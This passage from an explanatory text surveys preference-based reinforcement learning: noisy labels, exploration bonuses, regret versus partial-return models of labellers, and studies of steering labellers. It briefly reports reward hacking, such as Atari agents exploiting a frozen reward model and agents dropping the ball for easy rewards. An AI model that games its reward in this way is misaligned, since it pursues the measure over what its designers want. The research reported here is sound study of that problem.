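Wrong labels do more damage than the 10% allowance suggests. Lee and colleagues built simulated labellers with different weaknesses. Some skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, some declared ties, some gave most weight to the end of the clip, and some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Skipping and ties did little harm and helped on a difficult four-legged walking task, but wrong answers often led to poor performance.

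One response is to distrust labels to which the reward model r̂ gives a very low probability. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps a label only if its loss is below a moving threshold. If r̂ gives the labeller's choice a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, RIME treats the label as a mistake and reverses it. This depends on r̂ already being roughly right, so RIME starts training r̂ before any labels arrive.

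A simpler option is to change the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels than cross-entropy. This error is the distance between the label and the predicted probability. It cannot exceed 1, so the mistaken click on "near" would add 1 to the loss instead of 7. Cheng and colleagues compared several such remedies, all built on PEBBLE, after reversing 30% of simulated labels at random. Label smoothing, in the table below, means training on slightly less certain labels, such as 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%.

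| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

RIME still needs more labels when more of them are wrong. On Walker, its return at this error rate was 493 with 500 labels and 741 with 1,000.

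*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that check labels for one another. Each model selects the 60% of labels in a batch that best match its own predictions and passes them to the next model for training. The agent also gets one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of the labels reversed, it succeeded in up to 90% of attempts at robot-arm tasks, though the demonstrations account for some of that success.

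Both studies reversed labels at random, but people's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, such as confusing clips that look alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated several patterns and found that they usually reduced RIME's performance more than random errors did. With 10% of labels wrong, patterned errors were worse than random ones in 83% of cases. On a running task, RIME was not the best method in 94% of the settings, even though the competing methods had no error detection.

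The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. In one test, a small vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compared images of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 46% of the time, yet the agent still learned, whereas random errors at the same rate ruined training. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked almost the same, and confusing two nearly equal states does little harm. On the running task, errors did far more damage when they fell on pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain.

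### Tests with real labellers

Most of these results come from simulated labels, as they have from early on. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the follow-up to the original experiments, a program also did the labelling in most runs. When people do label, they are often the researchers. In *S-EPOA* (2024), the authors did the labelling, comparing 1.5-second clips using rules much like those of 2017.

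In a test closer to ordinary use, Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the hopper to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' choices contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from only 100 labels, while PEBBLE did much worse. The disagreements may have been mostly on close calls, as with the pole and cart. Some may not have been mistakes, since the experts' reward function is only one way of defining a good backflip.

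The disagreement can be even greater. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 55% and 60% of human labels contradicted the true reward in two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. Random clicking would be wrong only about half the time, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 60%. The labellers may have been judging something other than the sum of rewards in the clip. If so, filtering won't help, because a filter that follows the majority of the labels would keep the ones that contradict the reward and discard the rest.

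## Exploring so that the reward model sees what matters

When labellers judge only what a clip shows, the reward model can learn about deliveries only after the courier has made one and a labeller has compared a clip of it with something else. Suppose the labels have already settled the rewards for "near" (2), "far" (−1) and "go home" (0), but the courier has never tried "deliver". The reward model r̂ still outputs some number for that action, extrapolated from the others. "Far" looks better than "near" only if

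−1 + r̂(deliver) > 2, that is, r̂(deliver) > 3

The labellers have seen nothing worth more than 2, so the reward model would produce an estimate above 3 only by luck. The courier therefore stays nearby and never produces the clip that would correct the estimate. Labellers who follow the standard instructions for clips can't steer it towards the depot, so the courier has to explore.

Even when the courier makes a delivery, the reward model may not learn from it, because most behaviour never gets a label. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' experience. A courier that acts at random 10% of the time delivers on about one day in 400. If the system draws one-step clips at random, about one comparison in 210 includes a delivery, so about three of 700 labelled comparisons would include one.

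### Two things the agent doesn't know

The agent doesn't know how the world responds to its actions or what people prefer. If it tries "deliver" a hundred times, it learns what happens at the depot but not whether anybody likes it. A hundred more labels on "near" and "go home" would let it estimate those two rewards accurately, but teach it nothing about the depot. The agent has to act to learn about the world and needs people's answers to learn about their preferences, but they can only be asked about things it has already done.

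Undirected exploration only adds randomness to the agent's actions. The 2017 procedure relied on this, and Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that it ignores the preferences people have expressed. Directed exploration adds a bonus to the reward for visiting states that are measurably unfamiliar or uncertain. Most bonuses address either uncertainty about the world or uncertainty about preferences, but not both. A two-criterion strategy measures each separately, then weighs them together when choosing what to try.

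### Labels have to keep up with the agent

Christiano and colleagues tested reward models trained only on labels from the start of training. They used simulated labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

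A likely explanation is that a beginner at Pong loses almost every point. Early clips show many misses and few winning shots, so r̂ learns that missing is bad but learns little about winning. Once the agent can keep a rally going, it is in situations that no label covers.

The original procedure keeps collecting labels throughout training because the agent reaches new states as it improves. The early labels give the agent a sensible goal, and the later ones cover those new states.

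*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* describes an experiment in which the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward climbed while its actual score collapsed, because it had learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model. When labelling continues during training, labellers soon see clips of such behaviour and can mark them down. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when labelling had stopped.

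### Choosing which clips to show

Labels are scarce, so it makes sense to use them on the most informative pairs. Ideally, the system would ask for the label that is expected to improve the final policy the most. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, note that nobody can compute this expected improvement in practice, because it requires averaging over all the trajectories that the updated policy might produce. Practical methods use the reward model's uncertainty to choose pairs instead.

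The 2017 system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed. Each of its three reward networks predicted the labeller's choice, and the system showed the labeller the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks give clip 1 a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, either choice will count strongly against at least one of them. The method skips pairs for which all three networks predict 50%, since their predictions don't vary, and the clips in such a pair may be equally good. Lee and colleagues also tried entropy-based selection, which picks pairs with a predicted probability near 50% and so might well select two equally good clips.

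The results are mixed, and they all come from simulated labels. Selecting by disagreement hurt performance on some of the 2017 tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* found it no better than choosing at random, and dropped it because it also slowed down updates to the reward model. In the PEBBLE experiments, selecting by either kind of uncertainty beat random choice on a four-legged walking task but not on two simpler tasks.

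One problem may be that uncertain pairs are often hard for people to judge. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clip in which a robot arm barely moves. Its method draws pairs at random, keeps the 30% with the most movement, and from those picks pairs in which the arm moves in clearly different directions. But the labelling in the experiments was done by a program, for which every pair is equally easy to compare. Any gain therefore came from the content of the clips, and the benefit to human labellers is still a guess.

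### When labellers reward progress

In the driving game Enduro, an agent has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by acting at random. Agents trained with the A3C algorithm struggled to learn this from the true score, and simulated labels didn't help because they only reflect the score. Human labels worked better because, according to Christiano and colleagues, the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent got useful feedback before it had ever overtaken one.

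Suppose the courier's labellers also count arriving at the depot as progress, so r̂ scores "far" at 3 instead of −1. "Far, go home" now scores 3 and beats "near". The courier goes to the depot on most days, and a random choice there leads to a delivery about one day in 20 instead of one in 400. The labellers' knowledge of where good things happen has replaced most of the exploration, but they are no longer judging the step purely for its own worth.

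Changing the learning algorithm was enough to solve the exploration problem in Enduro, without human insight into overtaking. An appendix to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* compares A3C with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values. A3C scored 0 on Enduro with 5,500 simulated labels, while DQN scored 1,400 with 3,400 simulated labels and 1,600 with 6,800.

Rewarding progress can also backfire. In the 2018 experiments, a human labeller preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller penalised deaths, which the game's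 score doesn't, and the agent became passive. A courier that earned 3 for every arrival at the depot would have a similar problem if it could leave and come back all day.

### Showing the agent where to go

People can help more dependably by playing the game themselves. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used three to nine recorded episodes per game from an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings. Labellers, usually simulated, then compared clips of its behaviour, and the agent continued training by reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model. The recordings stayed in the agent's memory throughout, and an extra term in the training loss pushed it to rate the expert's actions above the alternatives.

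In some runs, the system also paired clips from the recordings with clips from the early agent and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. For the courier, a single recording of a delivery would supply a route to the depot, and the automatic label would mark what happens there as good before any labeller had looked at it.

Demonstrations helped most in the games where exploration is hardest. Without them, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels they got. On Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

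They didn't bring agents up to the expert's level in the hard games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached about 3,000 points with simulated labels, while the expert averaged 33,220. The same learning algorithm reached only 4,640 even with the true reward, so most of that gap doesn't come from the reward model. Labels from real people gave clearly worse results than simulated ones on this game, partly because it is unusually sensitive to labelling errors.

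Poor demonstrations can make agents perform worse. In Enduro, where the expert was weak, agents did better without the demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, and automatically preferring the expert's clips lowered the agent's score.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar states and uncertain rewards

Demonstrations need someone who can do the task. PEBBLE instead begins with a period of exploration without any labels, in which the agent's only reward is for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

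bonus(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among visited states)

The agent gets a larger bonus for visiting states that are farther from their nearest neighbours. As it fills in one region, the bonus there shrinks and the agent moves on. This raises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread. Labellers start comparing clips after 10,000 steps, when the clips show more varied and coherent behaviour than the twitching of an untrained robot.

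On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated labels matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. Part of PEBBLE's advantage comes from reusing old experience, but the initial exploration also helped. Adding it to the updated 2017 method improved results on two of the three tasks.

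Lee and colleagues also labelled some comparisons themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach the hopper to do a backflip, while the 2017 researchers had used 900. With 200, they taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward function had earned top scores by walking on one.

PEBBLE's bonus treats all new states alike. If the courier's town has a hundred side streets and one depot, it will spend most of its time in side streets. RUNE, the method of Liang and colleagues, looks for places where the reward is uncertain. It trains three reward networks and adds their standard deviation to their average:

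reward for training = average of the networks + β × their standard deviation

Suppose the three networks assign "deliver" rewards of 0, 2 and 4. The average is 2, below the 3 needed to make "far" attractive. The standard deviation is about 1.6, so the bonus is enough to make the courier go to the depot if β is above about 0.6. Once labellers have judged some deliveries, the networks give matching rewards and the bonus disappears. RUNE also lowers β steadily during training so that the agent eventually pursues only the learned reward.

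In practice the bonus is small, because RUNE limits rewards to between −1 and 1 and starts β at 0.05. It adds at most a few hundredths per step, so it can change only fairly close decisions. It also depends on the networks making different predictions for things they weren't trained on. If all three happen to predict a reward of 0 for "deliver", there is no bonus and the courier stays nearby.

With simulated labels on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, adding RUNE to PEBBLE raised the success rate from 86% to 99% at closing a window with 500 labels, and from 64% to 80% at unlocking a door with 2,500. These are averages of five runs, which varied widely. For door unlocking with RUNE, the standard deviation was 40 percentage points, the same as if four runs had succeeded every time and one had always failed. A single run can therefore account for a difference of 20 points. The differences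 do all favour RUNE, and bonuses for unfamiliar states also made PEBBLE learn faster, though by less than RUNE did.

Ni and colleagues argue that uncertain rewards are often irrelevant to the task. In their door-locking experiment, RUNE's agent showed no clear tendency to explore around the lock. SENIOR estimates how densely the positions in the preference data cluster around a point and how often the robot's gripper has been there. The exploration bonus is the first density divided by the second, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it is high at places that are common in the preference data but that the gripper seldom visits.

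If the courier delivers once and a labeller likes it, this bonus strongly encourages the courier to return, since it has hardly ever been there. Before the first delivery, the bonus doesn't help, because the preference data contain nothing from that part of town. SENIOR is therefore better suited to following up discoveries than to making them, for which it still relies on PEBBLE's initial exploration.

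On six Meta-World tasks with 250 to 1,000 simulated labels, PEBBLE succeeded 53% of the time alone, 60% with RUNE's bonus and 86% with SENIOR. Meta-Reward-Net, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's Q-values fit the labels, succeeded 54% of the time alone, 70% with RUNE's bonus and 97% with SENIOR. SENIOR's gains reflect both its exploration method and its way of choosing clips. Removing either slowed learning, and which mattered more varied by task.

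Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, doubt that bonuses for uncertain rewards guarantee deep enough exploration in long tasks. Their method uses no reward model and pushes the agent towards the states visited in preferred trajectories. But the agent also trains on the environment's own reward, so the method isn't a solution for a designer who has no such reward.

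### Planning with both kinds of uncertainty

All of these bonuses affect the agent's behaviour only through gradual training. *UBP2* is a two-criterion method that plans ahead instead. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several copies each of a reward model, a model of how the world responds and a value function. Before each action, the planner imagines many possible sequences of actions and scores each one by adding up:

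- the predicted rewards, plus a bonus for disagreement among the reward models
- a bonus for disagreement about which states will follow
- the predicted value of the final imagined state, plus a bonus for disagreement about that value

The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again. Once the labels run out, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

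For the courier, suppose the reward models again score "deliver" at 0, 2 and 4, and the disagreement about what happens at the depot is 1. If both disagreements are weighted by 0.5, "far, deliver" scores −1 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, more than the 2 for "near". With only one of these bonuses, it would score below 2. UBP2 sets the weights automatically during training.

On ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated labeller, UBP2's average success rate was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net and 60.8% for RUNE. These averages cover the whole of training, so they reflect both learning speed and final performance. The same planner without any bonuses or special choice of questions reached 62.6%, so planning alone contributed little. Nabail and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. The last column gives the gap between each version and the best one on that version's worst task.

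| Version | Average success | Largest shortfall on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% | 13.8 points |
| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% | 15.8 points |
| No bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% | 34.9 points |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the world | 69.8% | 26.0 points |
| Standard choice of questions | 69.3% | 27.7 points |
| None of these components | 62.6% | 37.8 points |

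Surprisingly, the bonus for reward uncertainty, on which RUNE is based, made almost no difference to the average. Uncertainty about the world mattered more, and so did the choice of questions, for which UBP2 favours pairs of clips with high and uncertain predicted rewards. Perhaps uncertainty about preferences is more useful for deciding what to ask than where to explore. This is tentative, because each version had only about five runs and the results varied widely between them.

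The researchers also prove that UBP2's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. The proof assumes that the models' uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, that the planner always finds the best plan and that errors in the value function shrink fast enough. The researchers acknowledge that the proof gives little information about how many labels this takes.

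### Exploring first and asking afterwards

The methods so far alternate between exploration and labelling, so labellers have to be available throughout training. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, REGIME, collects every trajectory first, then gets all the labels at once. This is called reward-agnostic exploration because the choice of trajectories doesn't depend on any estimate of the reward.

REGIME first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It describes each trajectory by a list of features and looks for two policies whose expected features differ in a way that the pairs chosen so far don't cover. It adds these two policies to the chosen pairs and repeats the search. It runs the policies and shows the resulting pairs of trajectories to labellers only after it has chosen all the pairs. It then fits the reward and computes the best policy.

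For the courier, the features could be counts of the four actions. Comparing "near" with "far, deliver" shows whether the trip is worth making when it ends in a delivery. Comparing "far, deliver" with "far, go home" shows which choice is better at the depot. Any other difference between the courier's possible days is a combination of these two differences, so REGIME needs only these two pairs, with repeated labels on each. The courier makes deliveries because they would be informative, before anyone has judged whether they are good.

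This seems to conflict with the endless Pong rallies, which came from collecting all the labels at the start, but the labellers there saw clips from a beginner agent. REGIME picks trajectories to cover everything that could matter to the reward, including behaviour that only a skilled agent would produce.

Under the theorem, the number of labels needed to find a policy within ε of the best grows in proportion to d²/ε², where d is the number of features per step. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many labels. The number of possible states doesn't affect the label count, whereas an earlier algorithm needed more labels when there were more states. More states still require more exploration, but that takes no human time. The bound also grows with the fifth power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task multiplies it by 32.

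The guarantee requires labellers to compare whole trajectories, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true returns. It also requires an accurate model of the world under every policy the agent might follow, and obtaining one may be the hardest part of a complicated task. Finally, the reward must be a weighted sum of features that the designer knows in advance. If those features leave out whether the parcel arrives intact, nothing in REGIME leads it to collect a careful delivery and a careless one for labellers to compare.

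## Checking whether labellers really ignore the future

REGIME's guarantee assumes that labellers' choices depend only on the rewards in the behaviour they see. Most of the simulated labellers in earlier experiments were programmed to choose this way, and the 2017 contractors were told to do the same. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do. They propose that someone watching a clip also judges how good its decisions are, given where those decisions lead. A labeller might then prefer the single step "far" to "near" because of the depot, and a designer would be wrong to interpret that choice as a comparison of immediate rewards.

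### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Write G for a clip's partial return and R for its regret. The two preference models apply the same logistic curve to different quantities:

Partial return: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

Regret: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₂ − R₁)))

The order is reversed in the second formula because less regret is better. Regret adds up V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a) over the steps of the clip, which comes to the following if chance plays no part:

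R = V∗(first state) − G − V∗(last state)

A clip therefore does well under the regret model if the agent collects a lot of reward or ends with better prospects than it started with. The regret for the courier's single step "far" is R = 9 − (−1) − 10 = 0, and for "near" it is R = 9 − 2 − 0 = 7. The partial-return model predicts that labellers choose "far" 5% of the time, and the regret model predicts 99.9%.

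Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but swerves and only scrapes the wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −5, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first. But the first car has gone from a safe position (value 0) to one where a crash is unavoidable (value −100), which is a regret of 100. The second car did as well as it could from where it started, so its regret is 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

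The models' predictions also differ when every step has the same reward, so that all clips of equal length have the same partial return. The partial-return model then predicts that labellers are equally likely to choose either clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the clip that makes progress. Clips from chess and football often have equal partial returns too, because nothing is scored for most of the game.

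Partial return and regret also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return. Under the regret model, buying the ticket was as bad a decision as it would have been if the ticket had lost, because Q∗ averages over possible outcomes. A third criterion, the change in expected return, falls between the two. It equals G + V∗(last state) − V∗(first state), so it accounts for future prospects but still rewards good luck. In a deterministic environment, it is regret with the sign reversed.

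When outcomes don't depend on chance, the partial-return and regret models predict the same preferences between complete attempts from the same starting point. A designer who compares only such attempts doesn't need to know which model labellers follow.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which model would be more useful if labellers followed it perfectly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels on all pairs of clips of a given length always determine which policies are optimal. The learned rewards may differ from the true ones, as long as they lead to the same optimal policies.

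The regret model is provably identifiable. Regret can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only when every action in a clip is optimal. The clips that labellers rank highest are therefore exactly the ones made up of optimal actions, and a complete ranking shows which actions are optimal in every state. The proof holds even if labellers make some random errors, as long as they choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time.

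The partial-return model lacks this guarantee in three settings.

The first case is when labellers never make mistakes. If the courier's reward for a delivery is cut from 10 to 2.5, "near" becomes the better first move, but error-free labellers who judge each step by its reward would still rank the steps in the same order. Labellers who judge by regret would change their answer, because the regret would now be 0.5 for "far" and 0 for "near". The same problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. If a gamble loses 10 half the time, it is worth taking only when the prize is above 10, but people who compare outcomes prefer winning to playing safe whether the prize is 9 or 11.

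Labellers' random errors can make the partial-return model work where it would otherwise fail, because how often labellers disagree indicates how far apart two rewards are. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch", because it requires labellers' errors to follow the assumed curve.

In the second setting, attempts at the task vary in length. Partial return can't determine the constant added to every reward, but regret depends on it. Subtracting 8 from each of the courier's rewards gives "far" a regret of 1 and "near" a regret of 0, which lowers the predicted share of labellers who choose "far" from 99.9% to 27%. If most labellers chose "far", that would rule out the shifted rewards.

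The third is one-step clips when the discount factor is unknown. Whether the courier should go "far" depends on how much tomorrow's reward counts today, which can't be inferred from comparisons of immediate rewards.

In simulations on 100 random grid tasks, Knox and colleagues generated labels with each model and then used the same model to learn from them. With 30 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 tasks and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. The gap was wider in some tasks with random outcomes. When a risky square gave a reward of 1,000 or -50 with equal probability, the regret model succeeded on all ten tasks and the partial-return model on none.

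All of this concerns ideal labellers. The theorem gives designers a reason to want labellers to judge by regret, but it isn't evidence that real labellers do.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid of streets. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the trip. Each move had a reward of −1, or −2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions presented these rewards as dollar amounts, and participants practised on several maps before labelling anything.

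They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips on a 10-by-10 map. For many of the pairs, the two models predict opposite choices. The researchers dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate G and R for every clip and check which predicted the labellers' choices better. The table shows the average loss per label, where lower is better.

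| Preference model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate fitted weights for starting value, partial return and final value | 0.548 |

The regret model fits the labels better than the partial return model, but neither predicts individual choices well. Regret's loss of 0.573 corresponds to giving the labeller's actual choice a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. The difference is convincing only because it adds up to about 85 units of log-likelihood over 1,812 labels. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither model.

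With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights in the last row are 0.94 on the final state's value and −0.53 on the starting state's value. Under pure regret they would be 1 and −1, and under pure partial return both would be 0. So participants counted where the van ended up almost as much as what it earned, but gave where it started only about half the weight it has under regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the change in value still correlated with people's choices, at about 0.3.

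The learned policies differed less than the theory might suggest. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often.

The gap between the models was far larger on the first 1,437 labels, where the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is random driving. But those labels included no clips that ran past the end of a trip, so they could not determine the constant in the reward. When the researchers removed only such clips from the full dataset, the partial-return model again scored −12.7. Its low score shows how badly an unknown constant can hurt performance, but is little evidence of what people were judging.

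Regret is also harder to fit. It depends on V∗, which changes every time the reward model r̂ changes, and solving the task again after each update would be slow. Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance and recorded the expected counts of features such as moves, coins and roadblocks for each policy from every state. Multiplying these counts by the current reward weights gives each policy's value, and the highest value approximates V∗. This is practical when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, six in this case. They left deep networks to later work.

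### Running the test

A designer can run the same kind of test on a small scale. Suppose labellers know the courier's rewards and compare the one-step clips "near" and "far" ten times, choosing "far" nine times. The log-likelihood of a model is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made:

Partial return: 9 × log 0.0474 + log 0.9526 ≈ −27.5

Regret: 9 × log 0.9991 + log 0.0009 ≈ −7.0

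Scores closer to zero are better. Regret's score is much closer to zero, but still slightly worse than a coin toss, which would score 10 × log 0.5 ≈ −6.9. Nearly all of the regret model's loss comes from the single vote for "near", to which it gave a chance of less than 1 in 1,000.

The remedy is to fit a reward scale for each model before comparing them. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged but changes how far the predicted choice probabilities are from 50%. With the rewards multiplied by 0.31, the regret model predicts "far" 90% of the time, which matches the labels. The partial-return model gives "near" the higher probability at every positive scale, so its fit is best when the rewards shrink towards zero and its predictions approach 50% for each option.

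| Model | Predicted choice of "far" | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood at the best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 5% | −27.5 | −6.9 |
| Regret | 99.9% | −7.0 | −3.3 |

After scaling, the labels are about 40 times more probable under regret than under partial return. That is good evidence from ten labels, though much weaker than the unscaled figures suggest. A researcher with more data should fit the scale on some of the labels and compare the models on the rest. Knox and colleagues did this ten times, holding out a different tenth of the labels each time.

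The test works only if the designer knows the rewards. If r̂ can take any values, the partial-return model can fit the same ten labels well by giving "far" a reward 2.2 higher than "near". How this affects the agent depends on how it is then trained. So the test has to use a practice task whose rewards the designer has set and taught to the labellers, in the hope that they judge the real task the same way.

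The choice of pairs also matters. Two full days from the same start can't distinguish the models, because both make the same predictions about them. Comparing "near" with "far" shows whether labellers look ahead, but not whether they allow for the starting position, since both clips start in the same place. Comparing "far" with "deliver" would help test that. Both are optimal decisions, so the regret model predicts an even split, while a labeller who adds the reward to the final state's value and ignores the starting state would lean towards "deliver", by 10 to 9. Ten answers from one person are weaker evidence about labellers in general than one answer from each of ten people.

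### Steering labellers towards a criterion

If labellers don't judge as the algorithm assumes, the designer can change the algorithm or try to change how the labellers judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of influencing labellers, using the same delivery game.

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw only the clips. Each group had 39 to 43 members. Nobody told participants to use the numbers. Showing these numbers isn't possible in practice, since a designer who could calculate them wouldn't need labels, but the experiment shows how far people can be influenced.

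The second experiment trained people to work out either partial return or regret. They calculated it for several clips, practised choosing by it, and got feedback on their choices. Those trained on partial return learned it as the "score so far". Those trained on regret learned the "biggest possible final score", meaning the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. (The starting value cancels because both clips in a comparison began in the same place.) Each group had ten people. In a follow-up, people got the same training and then labelled clips from a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards.

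The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine members.

The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended criterion.

| Method | Criterion | Control group | Steered group |
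|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

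In every control group, regret matched people's choices better than partial return did, which supports the earlier finding. Steering people towards partial return therefore requires a larger change. Training did so effectively, and its effect carried over to the new game. A one-line question moved people only about 10 percentage points, so roughly a third of their choices still contradicted the criterion. The 2017 instructions were more detailed than this question and may have worked better, but it would be unwise to assume that telling people to ignore the future is enough.

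Training people in regret didn't carry over to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated itself worse at working out the quantity it had been taught (4.6 against 6.0), but agreed more with the criterion it had learned (6.6 against 4.8). People seem to find regret more sensible as a standard but harder to calculate. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

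They also tried the question method in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with", meant to encourage judging by the change in expected return, raised the match with that criterion from 67.8% to 69.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. By another measure, the second question made choices fit the regret model significantly better, though it wasn't meant to. Designers should therefore test a question's wording before relying on it.

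Steering labellers usually improved the final policies as well, but training them to judge by partial return made the policies worse, even though they had learned the criterion. Labellers can follow the assumed model closely and still leave the reward undetermined if the pairs they compare are unsuitable. The clips in that experiment came from random actions, and too few of the pairs helped to fix the constant in the reward. Adding 50 suitable pairs with simulated labels improved the results.

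In these small studies, only nine or ten people produced the labels in most groups, but the significance tests treat each label as a separate observation, so the p-values are probably too low. The training may also have affected how well people understood the game. Only 1 of 11 people trained in regret failed the attention and comprehension checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The large shifts from showing the numbers and from training towards partial return are hard to dismiss, but the small differences between questions could easily be due to chance.

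### What labellers believe about the agent

Regret measures decisions against what an optimal agent would do next, but the agent in training may be far from optimal. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labellers judge actions by what they expect that agent to do. Its formula replaces A∗ in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the labeller imagines the agent following.

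A labeller who thinks the courier delivers with probability p sees a gap of 10p − 3 between "far" and "near". The predicted probability of choosing "far" is 99.9% for a labeller who expects a delivery every time, 88% for one who expects a delivery half the time, and 12% for one who expects a delivery one time in ten. These labellers want the same thing and know the same rewards, and differ only in how often they expect the courier to deliver.

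To see whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues showed people short videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups then compared the same kind of clips, with one car driving faster and the other more cautiously. All the driving in these clips was legal, so the only reason to worry about the faster car was what it might do later or how well it could repeat the manoeuvre.

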